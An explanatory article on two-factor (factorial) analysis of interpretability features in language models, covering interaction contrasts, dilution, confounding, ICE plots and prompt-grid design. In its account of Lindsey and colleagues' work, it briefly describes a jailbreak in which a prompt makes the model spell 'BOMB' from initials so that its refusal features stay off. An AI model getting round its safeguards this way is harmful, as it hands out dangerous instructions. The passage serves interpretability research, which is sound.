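# Two-factor analysis of features that respond to combinations of inputs

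## What it means for a feature to respond to a combination

Two-factor analysis tests whether a unit inside a neural network responds to a combination of two properties of its input or only to one of them. The researcher varies both properties, records the unit's activity for every pairing of their values, and checks whether the effect of one property changes with the other. The design comes from agriculture. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces it to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, who ran factorial experiments at the Rothamsted research station in England in the 1840s. A factorial experiment includes every combination of the conditions under study. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that no other design can reveal how factors interact.

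Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the two react to form chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write one for either substance alone, so neither word explains the refusal by itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what happens inside the model between the request and the refusal, and describes it in terms of features.

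### Features and how researchers find them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process each token separately using many neurons. Each neuron computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of its inputs, and then applies an activation function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that input.

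Neurons are awkward to study individually because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction, a neuron or a dictionary unit (described next) whose activity researchers take to represent some property of the input. This definition is loose, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

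To find such directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at one token, each feature in the dictionary has the activation

f = ReLU(w · (x − b) + c)

where w is the feature's own set of weights, c is its own bias, and b is an offset that all the features share. The SAE rebuilds x as b plus the sum of f × d over all features, d being the feature's direction. Training minimises the copying error plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues did this for a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

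A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features only redescribe a set of activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A feature's activation is zero until its pre-activation passes a threshold. With the attention patterns and normalisation held fixed for a particular prompt, the pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so each contribution can be measured. Contributions from "bleach" and "ammonia" would add up at that stage, but the threshold after the sum can make the feature seem to respond only to the pair.

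### Inside the refusal

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. On the bleach-and-ammonia prompt, they found features for single words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and a cluster of features for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, or related household products such as vinegar. This cluster feeds a chain of features, first for a harmful request from a human, then for an assistant that should refuse, and finally for opening a refusal with the word "I" (as in "I apologize").

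The transcoder only approximates the model, so they also suppressed groups of features in the model itself and observed its replies. With the dangers-of-mixing cluster suppressed, the refusal features were no longer active and the model wrote the advertisement. A warning still appeared later in the text because the suppression did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply. With the harmful-request features suppressed instead, the model no longer refused outright, but it retained the knowledge of the danger and produced something like a public safety notice. The suppression was heavy, pushing features to minus two or three times their normal value rather than to zero. Even so, the results are good evidence that the cluster matters for the refusal. These experiments do not show what activates the cluster.

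The same paper has a second case in which the pair seems to have more effect than its parts. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which lead to a refusal. A trick prompt can get the model to spell out "BOMB" from the initials of other words. The making-a-bomb features then stay off at that word, and the model keeps answering. Lindsey and colleagues found that forcing one of these features on at that point could make the model refuse immediately. Forcing on features for the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal only to 6%.

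Both are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Two factors and four cells

The terms for describing such cases exactly come from factorial experiments. A factor is an input property that the researcher deliberately varies, and its levels are the values it takes. Bleach and ammonia can each be a factor with two levels, absent and present. A factor can also have more than two levels. For example, the cleaning product in the prompt could be a factor with the levels soap, vinegar and bleach. A cell is a combination of one level from each of the two factors. Two factors with two levels each make four cells, and the average responses in them are written y11 (both inputs present), y10 (only the first), y01 (only the second) and y00 (neither). The response can be a feature's activation or something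 the model does, such as refusing.

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single fixed level of the other. Adding bleach to a prompt without ammonia changes the response by y10 − y00, and adding it to a prompt with ammonia changes the response by y11 − y01. The main effect of bleach, also called its marginal effect, is the average of these two changes. In *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, Zhao and Ding (2021) call simple effects "conditional effects" and note that any average needs weights and that the standard main effect weights each level of the other factor equally.

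An interaction is the difference between the two simple effects:

(y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

Starting from ammonia instead of bleach gives the same number. Epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls a response superadditive when the contrast is positive and subadditive when it is negative. When the contrast is zero, the two effects add.

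Four small tables show what these quantities measure. All four are symmetric in the inputs A and B, so the effects of B are the same as those of A.

| Response | y00 | y01 | y10 | y11 | Simple effect of A, B absent | Simple effect of A, B present | Main effect of A | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
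| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

AND and OR have identical main effects. In both, each input raises the response by half a unit on average, although no prompt in either table shows a change of that size. The contrast distinguishes them because it has opposite signs for the two. Averages are even less informative for XOR, whose main effects are zero even though changing either input alone always changes the response. Something close to XOR occurs in ordinary language. Tsang and colleagues give "not good" and "not bad" as examples of interacting words in film reviews. If one factor is "good" or "bad", the other is the presence of "not", and positive phrases score 1 and negative phrases 0, the four phrases produce the XOR table.

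The contrast measures departure from an additive model, but interaction can also be measured as departure from a multiplicative one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes both versions. On the multiplicative scale, there is no interaction when the ratio (y11 × y00) / (y10 × y01) equals 1. The two scales can give different results. For example, responses of 1, 2, 2 and 4 have a contrast of 1, which indicates an interaction, but a ratio of 1, which indicates none. The contrast is usually more practical for features from a sparse dictionary because most of their activations are exactly zero, which can leave the ratio undefined. For the AND table, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

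Published numbers also depend on how the analyst codes the levels. Zhao and Ding show that regressions with different codings estimate the same interaction and differ only by a scaling factor. The coefficient equals the contrast when absent and present are coded as 0 and 1, and is a quarter of the contrast when they are coded as −1 and +1.

### Three claims and the cells they need

"This feature responds to bleach and ammonia" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

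Saying that a feature responds to a combination may mean only that each input changes its activation in at least some circumstances. Three cells can be enough to establish this. If y10 and y01 both differ from y00, then bleach and ammonia each have an effect. But the same three cells cannot rule the claim out. In the AND table they are all zero, and the feature responds only in the unmeasured cell, y11.

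A stronger claim is that the response to one input depends on the other. This is an interaction, and testing for one requires all four cells. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 with bleach alone, 1 with ammonia alone and 2 with both. If the activation with neither is 0, the effects are additive and the contrast is 0. If the activation with neither is 1, neither substance changes the activation by itself, but the two together raise it by 1, so the contrast is 1.

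The strongest claim is that the feature responds only when both inputs are present. Such a feature is conjunctive, meaning that y11 is clearly above zero and the other three cells are at or near zero. A positive contrast is not enough to show this, because responses of 0, 1, 1 and 3 have the same contrast as the AND table, yet that feature responds to either input alone. All four cells are necessary here too. A feature that detects whether two inputs match gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, and without y00 it would look conjunctive.

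A conjunctive feature always has an interaction, and a feature with an interaction always responds to both inputs. The converses are false, because the additive feature responds to both inputs without an interaction, and the OR and XOR features have an interaction without being conjunctive.

For bleach and ammonia, Lindsey and colleagues show the model's behaviour in three of the four cells. It complies with bleach alone, complies with ammonia alone and refuses both together. The missing prompt would ask for a cleaning advertisement with neither substance, and the model would almost certainly comply, so the refusal very probably follows the AND table. The evidence on the features covers only one cell, because the published graph and the suppression experiments all use the prompt with both substances. The dangers-of-mixing cluster may well be conjunctive, as its label implies, but it may instead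 be half active whenever bleach comes up and too weak at that level to set off the refusal chain. Recording the cluster's activation on the other three prompts would decide between these.

### Token-in-context features

Conjunctive features, or features that look conjunctive, are common in dictionaries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a large class of them, which they called token-in-context features, where one factor is the token and the other is the kind of text around it. One feature responds to "the" in mathematical prose, and another to "<" in HTML. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

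Many of these features appear as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary tends to contain features for a token in any context, or for a context whatever the token. In a larger dictionary, these split into narrower features, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary has a single feature for "the" in mathematics, which makes words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to come next. A larger one has separate features for "the" in machine learning (favouring "dataset" and "classifier") and in abstract algebra (favouring "quotient" and "subgroup"). Whether a researcher finds a conjunctive feature therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The conjunction is also not always exact, since the feature for "the" in mathematics responds to words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows.

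Later work suggests that a network can represent a combination of properties without any single dictionary unit representing it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for SAE units that match the intersection of two properties of a token's spelling, such as its first and second letters. It scored units by F1, which combines the share of the right tokens that a unit activates on with the share of its activations that are on the right tokens. Across 11,484 test cases for first and second letters, the best single unit scored above 0.7 in only 0.3% of cases, and rules that combined several units did so in 1.3%. The test used isolated tokens, so its results don't bear directly on token-in-context features.

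The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature responds to a combination when it responds only to a token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidate reasoning features had more than half of their activation on those tokens. A feature with a high score could respond to "the" only in mathematics or to "the" anywhere. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the feature's activation on "the" in text unrelated to mathematics.

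## How averaging over a second input hides an effect

A feature for "the" in mathematics and a feature for "the" in any text both activate more on average in passages with "the" than in passages without it. Comparing these averages cannot distinguish the two features because each average mixes mathematical and other passages in whatever proportions the sample contains. This mixing can make a real effect look small or absent, or make an input with no effect seem to have one.

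### The marginal effect as a weighted average

Let p be the share of prompts that mention ammonia, and suppose this share is the same among prompts with bleach and prompts without it. The mean activation is then (1 − p) × y10 + p × y11 with bleach, and (1 − p) × y00 + p × y01 without. Subtracting the second from the first gives

marginal effect of bleach = (1 − p) × (y10 − y00) + p × (y11 − y01)

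The two differences in brackets are the simple effects of bleach, first without ammonia and then with it. If the second factor, B, has more than two levels, the same steps give

marginal effect of A = sum over the levels of B of (share of data at that level) × (simple effect of A at that level)

The main effects in the earlier tables give every level of B equal weight. Zhao and Ding allow any weights and suggest choosing them to match the population of interest. If a programme will eventually give B to a third of the population, weights of 2/3 without B and 1/3 with B describe the effect of A better than equal weights. They also show that changing p, the weight on having B, changes the marginal effect by the change in p times the interaction contrast, so the weights make no difference when there is no interaction.

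Some medical trials depend on their treatments not interacting. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, describe ISIS-2, which randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither. The investigators estimated the effect of each drug without the other by using all the patients and averaging over the other drug. This works only if the two drugs don't interact, and the investigators reported that the effects on deaths appeared additive.

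Without evidence of that kind, we can infer little about either simple effect from the main effect. In the 1930s the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the simple effects, so one simple effect is the main effect minus the interaction and the other is their sum. A main effect of 0.3 is therefore compatible with simple effects of 0.3 and 0.3, 0 and 0.6, or −0.3 and 0.9.

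### Dilution

The grid below gives invented activations for a feature that responds to a large amount of something when a second condition also holds. The amount could be how much bleach the prompt mentions, in six steps from a capful to a bucketful, and the condition could be that the prompt also mentions ammonia.

| | Amount 1 | Amount 2 | Amount 3 | Amount 4 | Amount 5 | Amount 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
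| Condition absent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Condition present | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Simple effect of the condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average effect of the condition over the six amounts is 0.2. This is a third of its effect at high amounts, and its effect isn't 0.2 at any of the six amounts.

Averaging over the condition can also hide the effect of the amount. Going from a low amount (levels 1 to 4) to a high one (5 or 6) raises the activation by 0.6 when the condition is present and doesn't change it when the condition is absent. If half the prompts meet the condition, as in a balanced grid, the marginal effect of a high amount is 0.3. If only 5% of natural text meets the condition, the marginal effect for the same feature is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The mean activation is then 0.13 at high amounts and 0.10 at low ones, a difference that modest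 noise could easily obscure.

Averaging also dilutes the marginal effect of the condition. If only 2% of texts mention a high amount, whether or not the condition holds, that effect is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The feature would look unresponsive to both inputs even though its activation rises sevenfold when they occur together.

The average effect of a high amount in ordinary text is 0.03. This figure is needed to predict the feature's mean activation on such text, but it is a poor guide to what the feature responds to.

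### Cancellation

Now suppose a high amount raises the activation by 0.6 when the condition is present and lowers it by 0.6 when it is absent. In a balanced grid, the marginal effect of the amount is zero, as in the XOR table.

Effects rarely cancel exactly in natural data. If the condition holds in 75% of a corpus, the marginal effect is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it holds in 25%, the marginal effect is −0.3. Two careful researchers using different corpora could therefore report effects in opposite directions for the same feature. Dilution cannot cause this disagreement, since an average of effects that are all zero or positive can't be negative.

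### Confounding

In both calculations, the second input was equally common at every level of the first. This is often not true of natural text, because related words appear together. Suppose that a feature responds to ammonia but not to bleach, and that ammonia appears in 80% of texts that mention bleach but only 10% of texts that don't.

| | Activation, ammonia absent | Activation, ammonia present | Share of texts with ammonia | Mean activation |
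|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach absent | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.16 |
| Bleach present | 0.1 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.58 |

Texts with bleach have a mean activation 0.42 higher than texts without it, even though both simple effects of bleach are zero. The entire difference comes from ammonia. Writing p1 for the share of ammonia among texts with bleach and p0 for the share among texts without, the difference in means is

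(1 − p1) × (y10 − y00) + p1 × (y11 − y01) + (p1 − p0) × (y01 − y00)

The first two terms are the weighted average from before. The last term is the effect of ammonia multiplied by the difference in how often ammonia appears. Here that product is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association between two variables that appears, vanishes or reverses when one splits the population into groups. A small change to the example produces a reversal. If bleach lowers the activation by 0.1 in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.1 without ammonia and from 0.7 to 0.6 with it, the mean activation still rises from 0.25 in texts without bleach to 0.50 in texts with it. Confounding accounts for this case, though Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that it cannot account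 for every case of the paradox.

A balanced grid makes p1 and p0 equal, so the last term disappears. Reweighting natural text can do the same if the text includes every cell. If bleach never appears without ammonia, the data contain no observations of y10 to reweight, and the researcher has to write prompts that include bleach but not ammonia. Balancing the data does not prevent dilution or cancellation.

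### Partial dependence and individual curves

Statisticians met the same problem when they tried to describe what a complicated prediction model does with one of its inputs. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed the partial dependence plot. To draw one, the analyst picks an input and a value for it, sets the input to that value in every row of the data, leaves the rest of each row unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. If F is the model and the data have N rows, the height of the curve at the value v is

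(1/N) × [F(v, rest of row 1) + F(v, rest of row 2) + … + F(v, rest of row N)]

Partial dependence assigns every value of the chosen input to every row, so the other inputs have the same distribution at each point on the curve. Friedman contrasts this with averaging only the rows that already have the value v, which would include apparent effects of inputs that merely occur together with the chosen one. Partial dependence therefore accounts for confounding among the model's inputs. But it is still a weighted average of simple effects, and Friedman considers it a useful summary only if the chosen input's effect does not depend too strongly on the others.

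Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, plotted the same predictions without averaging them. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each row, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. The curves are parallel if the chosen input does not interact with the others, so curves with different shapes show that the model contains an interaction.

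They demonstrated the difference on 1,000 simulated observations from the equation

Y = 0.2 × X1 − 5 × X2 + 10 × X2 × (1 if X3 ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

with all three inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of Y against X2 is −5 when X3 is negative and +5 otherwise. About half the observations fall in each group, so the average slope is close to zero. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model made of many small decision trees, and its partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat. On the ICE plot, the individual curves clearly rose or fell depending on the row.

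The partial dependence curve for X3 was flat too, while the individual curves crossed near zero. Goldstein and colleagues plotted the slope of each curve and saw that the interaction was concentrated between about −0.025 and 0.025, where X3 passes the threshold in the equation.

A similar pattern appeared in real data from a trial of 156 patients given either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The partial dependence curve for the choice of treatment was flat, but the individual curves ranged from a predicted fall of three points on a depression scale to a rise of three. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine. These predictions from a fitted model do not by themselves establish that marriage changes how patients respond.

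For a feature in a language model, the researcher does not need to fit a model, because the network is already the function to plot. Suppose the researcher has 100 prompts, five of which meet the condition in the invented grid, and rewrites each prompt once for each of the six amounts. The partial dependence curve stays at 0.10 for the first four amounts and rises to 0.13 for the last two. The ICE plot has 95 flat lines and five that jump from 0.1 to 0.7 between the fourth and fifth amounts.

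The ICE plot does not show what the five prompts have in common. One way to find out is to colour the curves by a second input, as Goldstein and colleagues did, but this requires guessing which input to use. Friedman used another option, a partial dependence plot over two inputs at once. In his model of the titanium content of garnets, the predictions hardly changed with gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, or with zirconium when gallium was at its lowest. As either increased, the effect of the other grew.

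Both kinds of plot also require predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur in the data. In another simulation, Goldstein and colleagues left out every case in which two inputs were both positive. The fitted model still predicted a steep rise in that empty region. They recommend marking the observed value on each curve so readers can see where the data end. An edited prompt can cause the same problem, since the network will produce an activation even for a text unlike anything in its training data.

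### Varying one input at a time

A common way to investigate a feature is to take one prompt, change one thing and see whether the activation changes. This amounts to setting p to 0 or 1 in the formula, so it measures a single simple effect.

In the invented grid, the activation is 0.1 at amount 1 with the condition absent. Raising the amount alone or adding the condition alone leaves it at 0.1, so the researcher would conclude that neither input matters. At amount 6 with the condition present, returning the amount to 1 or removing the condition lowers the activation by 0.6. If these effects were independent, making both changes would lower it by 1.2, but it falls by only 0.6, which shows that the inputs interact.

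No single baseline works for every feature. In the OR table, each input has an effect only when the other is absent, so a prompt containing both is the wrong baseline. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the classifier's output, even though the words together determine it. They point out that leaving interactions unmeasured amounts to assuming they are zero.

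Walwyn and colleagues recount that Fisher also saw a benefit in factorial experiments besides revealing interactions. He argued in 1935 that a conclusion has a broader basis when the experimenter varies the other factors than when they stay constant. On that view, a main effect from a varied set of prompts is better evidence than a simple effect from one prompt, as long as the researcher also checks whether the simple effects agree.

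Regression can hide the effect too. As Zhao and Ding show, when the levels are coded 0 and 1 and the model includes an interaction term, the coefficient on bleach estimates its effect without ammonia. This coefficient is zero for any conjunctive feature, so a reader who mistakes it for the overall effect would conclude that bleach has no effect.

Popular methods for explaining a model's output have a related weakness. Tsang and colleagues note that several of them, including SHAP, score each input individually. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. For a prompt with both bleach and ammonia, bleach contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second under the AND table. Under the OR table, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so its score is 0.5 in both cases. Other methods split a response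 into separate terms for inputs and their interactions, which helps when there are many inputs.

Comparing a feature's mean activation on two sets of natural text risks both dilution and confounding. Looking at the whole distribution is an easy improvement. If the condition holds in 5% of texts, the mean activation at high amounts is 0.13, but a histogram shows 95% of the texts at 0.1 and a separate group at 0.7. The researcher can then read the texts in that group to find what they share, though the feature may not need all of it.

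### Top-activating examples

Researchers often describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This avoids dilution because the strongest responses appear at the top of the list even if they are rare. In the invented grid, every text on the list would have a high amount and the condition present, and a reader would probably notice both.

The list of top examples would not show that both inputs are necessary. In the additive table, the highest activation is also in the cell with both inputs, so the top examples would look the same as for the AND table. Even a feature that does not respond to bleach could have bleach in nearly all its top examples if most texts about ammonia also mention bleach. The other three cells would distinguish these cases, but the list leaves them out.

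Top examples can mislead even about a single input. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated one neuron most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events with dates, and in novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons the team examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

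They also asked two annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a randomly chosen direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the result is a serious warning because a random direction has no meaning to discover. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that a convincing description in this setting does not distinguish one of the model's own neurons from a random direction. Whether the model uses the direction is a separate, causal question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also treats highly activating examples as correlational evidence that researchers cannot rely on alone.

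Sampling texts from the whole range of activations can help, because weaker responses may show that one input is enough to activate the feature. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores descriptions of a feature by how accurately a language model can use them to judge which texts activate it. For one feature, a description based on the whole range scored 0.93, and one based on only the top examples scored 0.74. For another feature, the whole-range description scored 0.54 and the top-examples description scored 0.89. Wider sampling also cannot fill a cell for which the corpus has no text. If there are no passages with a bucketful of bleach but without ammonia, someone has to write them.

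## Building the grid of prompts

A published experiment that varied one factor is a convenient starting point for a grid of prompts, because adding a second factor takes only one more sentence.

### A sweep over one factor

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. For every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, they had the model write 12 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion. They recorded the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged over all its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.

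Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which those activations varied (enough to explain half the variance), and removed these directions from the vectors.

One test of the vectors used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from safe to dangerous doses of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. The team presented the sentence as a user's message and measured the vectors' activity about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that as the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector grew steadily more active and the "calm" vector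 less active.

Since only the number changed, the other words in the prompt cannot explain the trend. Larger numbers might still raise "afraid" regardless of what they count. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, repeated the sweep in three families of open models. They included a step count to control for this, but they used these same prompts to select the vectors they show. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, ran six numerical templates on Llama 3.1 8B and tracked four emotions in each. The trend had the expected direction in 19 of the 24 cases and was strong in 20 of the 24 (a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value), so at least one strong trend went the wrong way.

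The Tylenol sweep varies one factor, the dose, so it measures only the simple effect of dose when the prompt mentions nothing else the user took.

### Predicting the cells and choosing the levels

Alcohol is a natural second factor, since heavy drinking can make a large dose of paracetamol more dangerous. The sentence "I also drank a lot of alcohol tonight" adds it to the prompt. No one has reported running this experiment, and the numbers below are invented.

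The first step is to write down the pattern of cells the hypothesis predicts. "The vector responds to dose and alcohol" is too vague, because it fits at least the three patterns in the table.

| Activation of "afraid" | 1,000 mg | 2,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg | 6,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alcohol | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alcohol adds a fixed amount | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
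| Alcohol doubles the response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Alcohol makes smaller doses alarming | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If alcohol adds a fixed amount, its effect is 0.2 at every dose and there is no interaction. If it doubles the response, its effect grows from 0 at the lowest dose to 0.6 at the highest. In the last row, the effect is 0.3 at 4,000 mg but 0 at the lowest and highest doses, 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. A researcher who tested only those two doses would calculate an interaction contrast of zero and conclude that alcohol makes no difference.

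The doses should therefore be closest together where the hypothesis predicts a change. The usual adult limit for paracetamol is 4,000 mg a day, so steps of 500 mg between 2,000 and 6,000 mg would be sensible, with fewer levels outside that range. Giving every dose the same number of digits also helps, because a tokenizer may split "500" and "1000" into different numbers of tokens. In a related experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues compared 1000 mg with 8000 mg, which differ only in the first digit.

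Writing out the cells can also rule out a hypothesis before the experiment starts. In the published sweep, activation of the "afraid" vector rose without any mention of alcohol, so the vector is very unlikely to be conjunctive for dose and alcohol. A conjunctive response is more plausible in a narrower feature, such as one for dangerous combinations of drugs.

### A matched sentence for the absent condition

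The simplest way to remove alcohol from a prompt is to leave out the second sentence, but this also shortens the prompt, puts the colon earlier and after different words, and removes the user's mention of drinking anything. Any of these other changes could affect the activation, and in the grid that would look like an effect of alcohol.

"I also drank a lot of water tonight" avoids most of this. It differs from the alcohol sentence by only one word and has the same length, grammar, position and topic. The researcher should still check that the model's tokenizer splits "alcohol" and "water" into the same number of tokens.

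With this control, the grid measures the effect of alcohol compared with water. Water may have its own effect, for example because drinking a lot of it suggests that the user is being careful. If water lowers "afraid" by the same amount at every dose, the main effect of alcohol looks too large but the interaction is unchanged. If it lowers "afraid" only at high doses, it creates an interaction that has nothing to do with alcohol. Adding a row with the sentence "I also drank a lot of juice tonight" would help detect this, because the juice and water rows should agree. The prompt with no second sentence is also worth including as a row so that readers can compare the grid with the original sweep.

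*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that an unmatched comparison can be badly misleading. Earlier researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to distinguish prompts that test a model from ordinary requests. Test prompts usually come in a rigid format such as multiple choice, and ordinary requests usually don't, so purpose and format vary together. Devbunova crossed the two factors on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts in each cell that a probe labelled as tests.

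| Cells used to train the probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary request, casual format | Ordinary request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual ones | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe responds almost entirely to format. It appears to work very well on the two cells that earlier studies compared, and the problem shows up only on the other two. The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the casual test prompts come from one collection of dialogues, which the probe may have learned to recognise. They are also shorter than the rest, because Devbunova matched length only between the two usual cells.

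Having a language model write the matched texts gives looser control than a fixed template. Scherbakov and colleagues generated pairs of stories from a shared setup, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. A simple classifier that used only the words could usually tell the two sides apart. Across 1,036 pairs of concepts, the median probability that it ranked a random story from one side above a random story from the other was 0.986, where guessing would give 0.5. In the stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Generated texts can also contain extra material, and Devbunova found that some of the rewritten prompts included answers to their own questions. Removing these raised the share of prompts that the first probe labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

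### Further controls

An interaction between dose and alcohol might appear because any bad news raises "afraid" more when the dose is already alarming, rather than because the vector responds to mixing drugs. The researcher can test this by replacing alcohol with an unrelated misfortune, such as "I also lost a lot of money tonight", and using "I also saved a lot of money tonight" as the matching version without the misfortune. If this grid shows the same interaction, the vector is combining degrees of alarm and the hypothesis about drugs is wrong. A bland condition such as watching television would be too weak a control because it might not change "afraid" at any dose.

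The order of the statements needs to vary too. A language model processes text from left to right, so activations on the second sentence can depend on the first but not the reverse, and the sentence nearest the colon may have more influence. Half the prompts should therefore mention the drink first, with "also" moved to the new second sentence: "I drank a lot of alcohol tonight. I also just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." It is best to inspect the two orders separately before averaging them, because the average would dilute an interaction that occurs in only one order.

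Paraphrases help protect against the effects of a particular wording, which can be large. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on working out who receives an object, and found that replacing one object phrase with another changed accuracy by 85 percentage points. If a grid uses only one wording, it could show an interaction that depends on a phrase no one thought important.

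Some cells in the grid may not make sense. A user could plausibly have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, but 80,000 mg looks like a typing error, and the model may treat it as one. Other pairs of factors produce combinations that make even less sense. Devbunova rewrote only the ordinary requests that could sensibly become benchmark questions. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which compared open and settled gains and losses, left neutral outcomes out of a set of test prompts because the generated wording was ambiguous.

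It is reasonable to drop text that makes no sense, but dropping a topic from only one of the four cells can reintroduce confounding, because the cells then contain different mixtures of topics. It is safer to drop the topic from all four. If the text for almost every topic makes no sense in the same cell, the two factors probably can't vary independently in realistic text, and the researcher should choose different levels.

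### Where to read the activation

A feature has an activation at every token, and a vector can be read at every layer, so the same prompts can give many different grids. The hypothesis should determine the position where the activation is read. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express. Activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those at the colon. Activations at the colon correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than those at the end of the message did (0.59).

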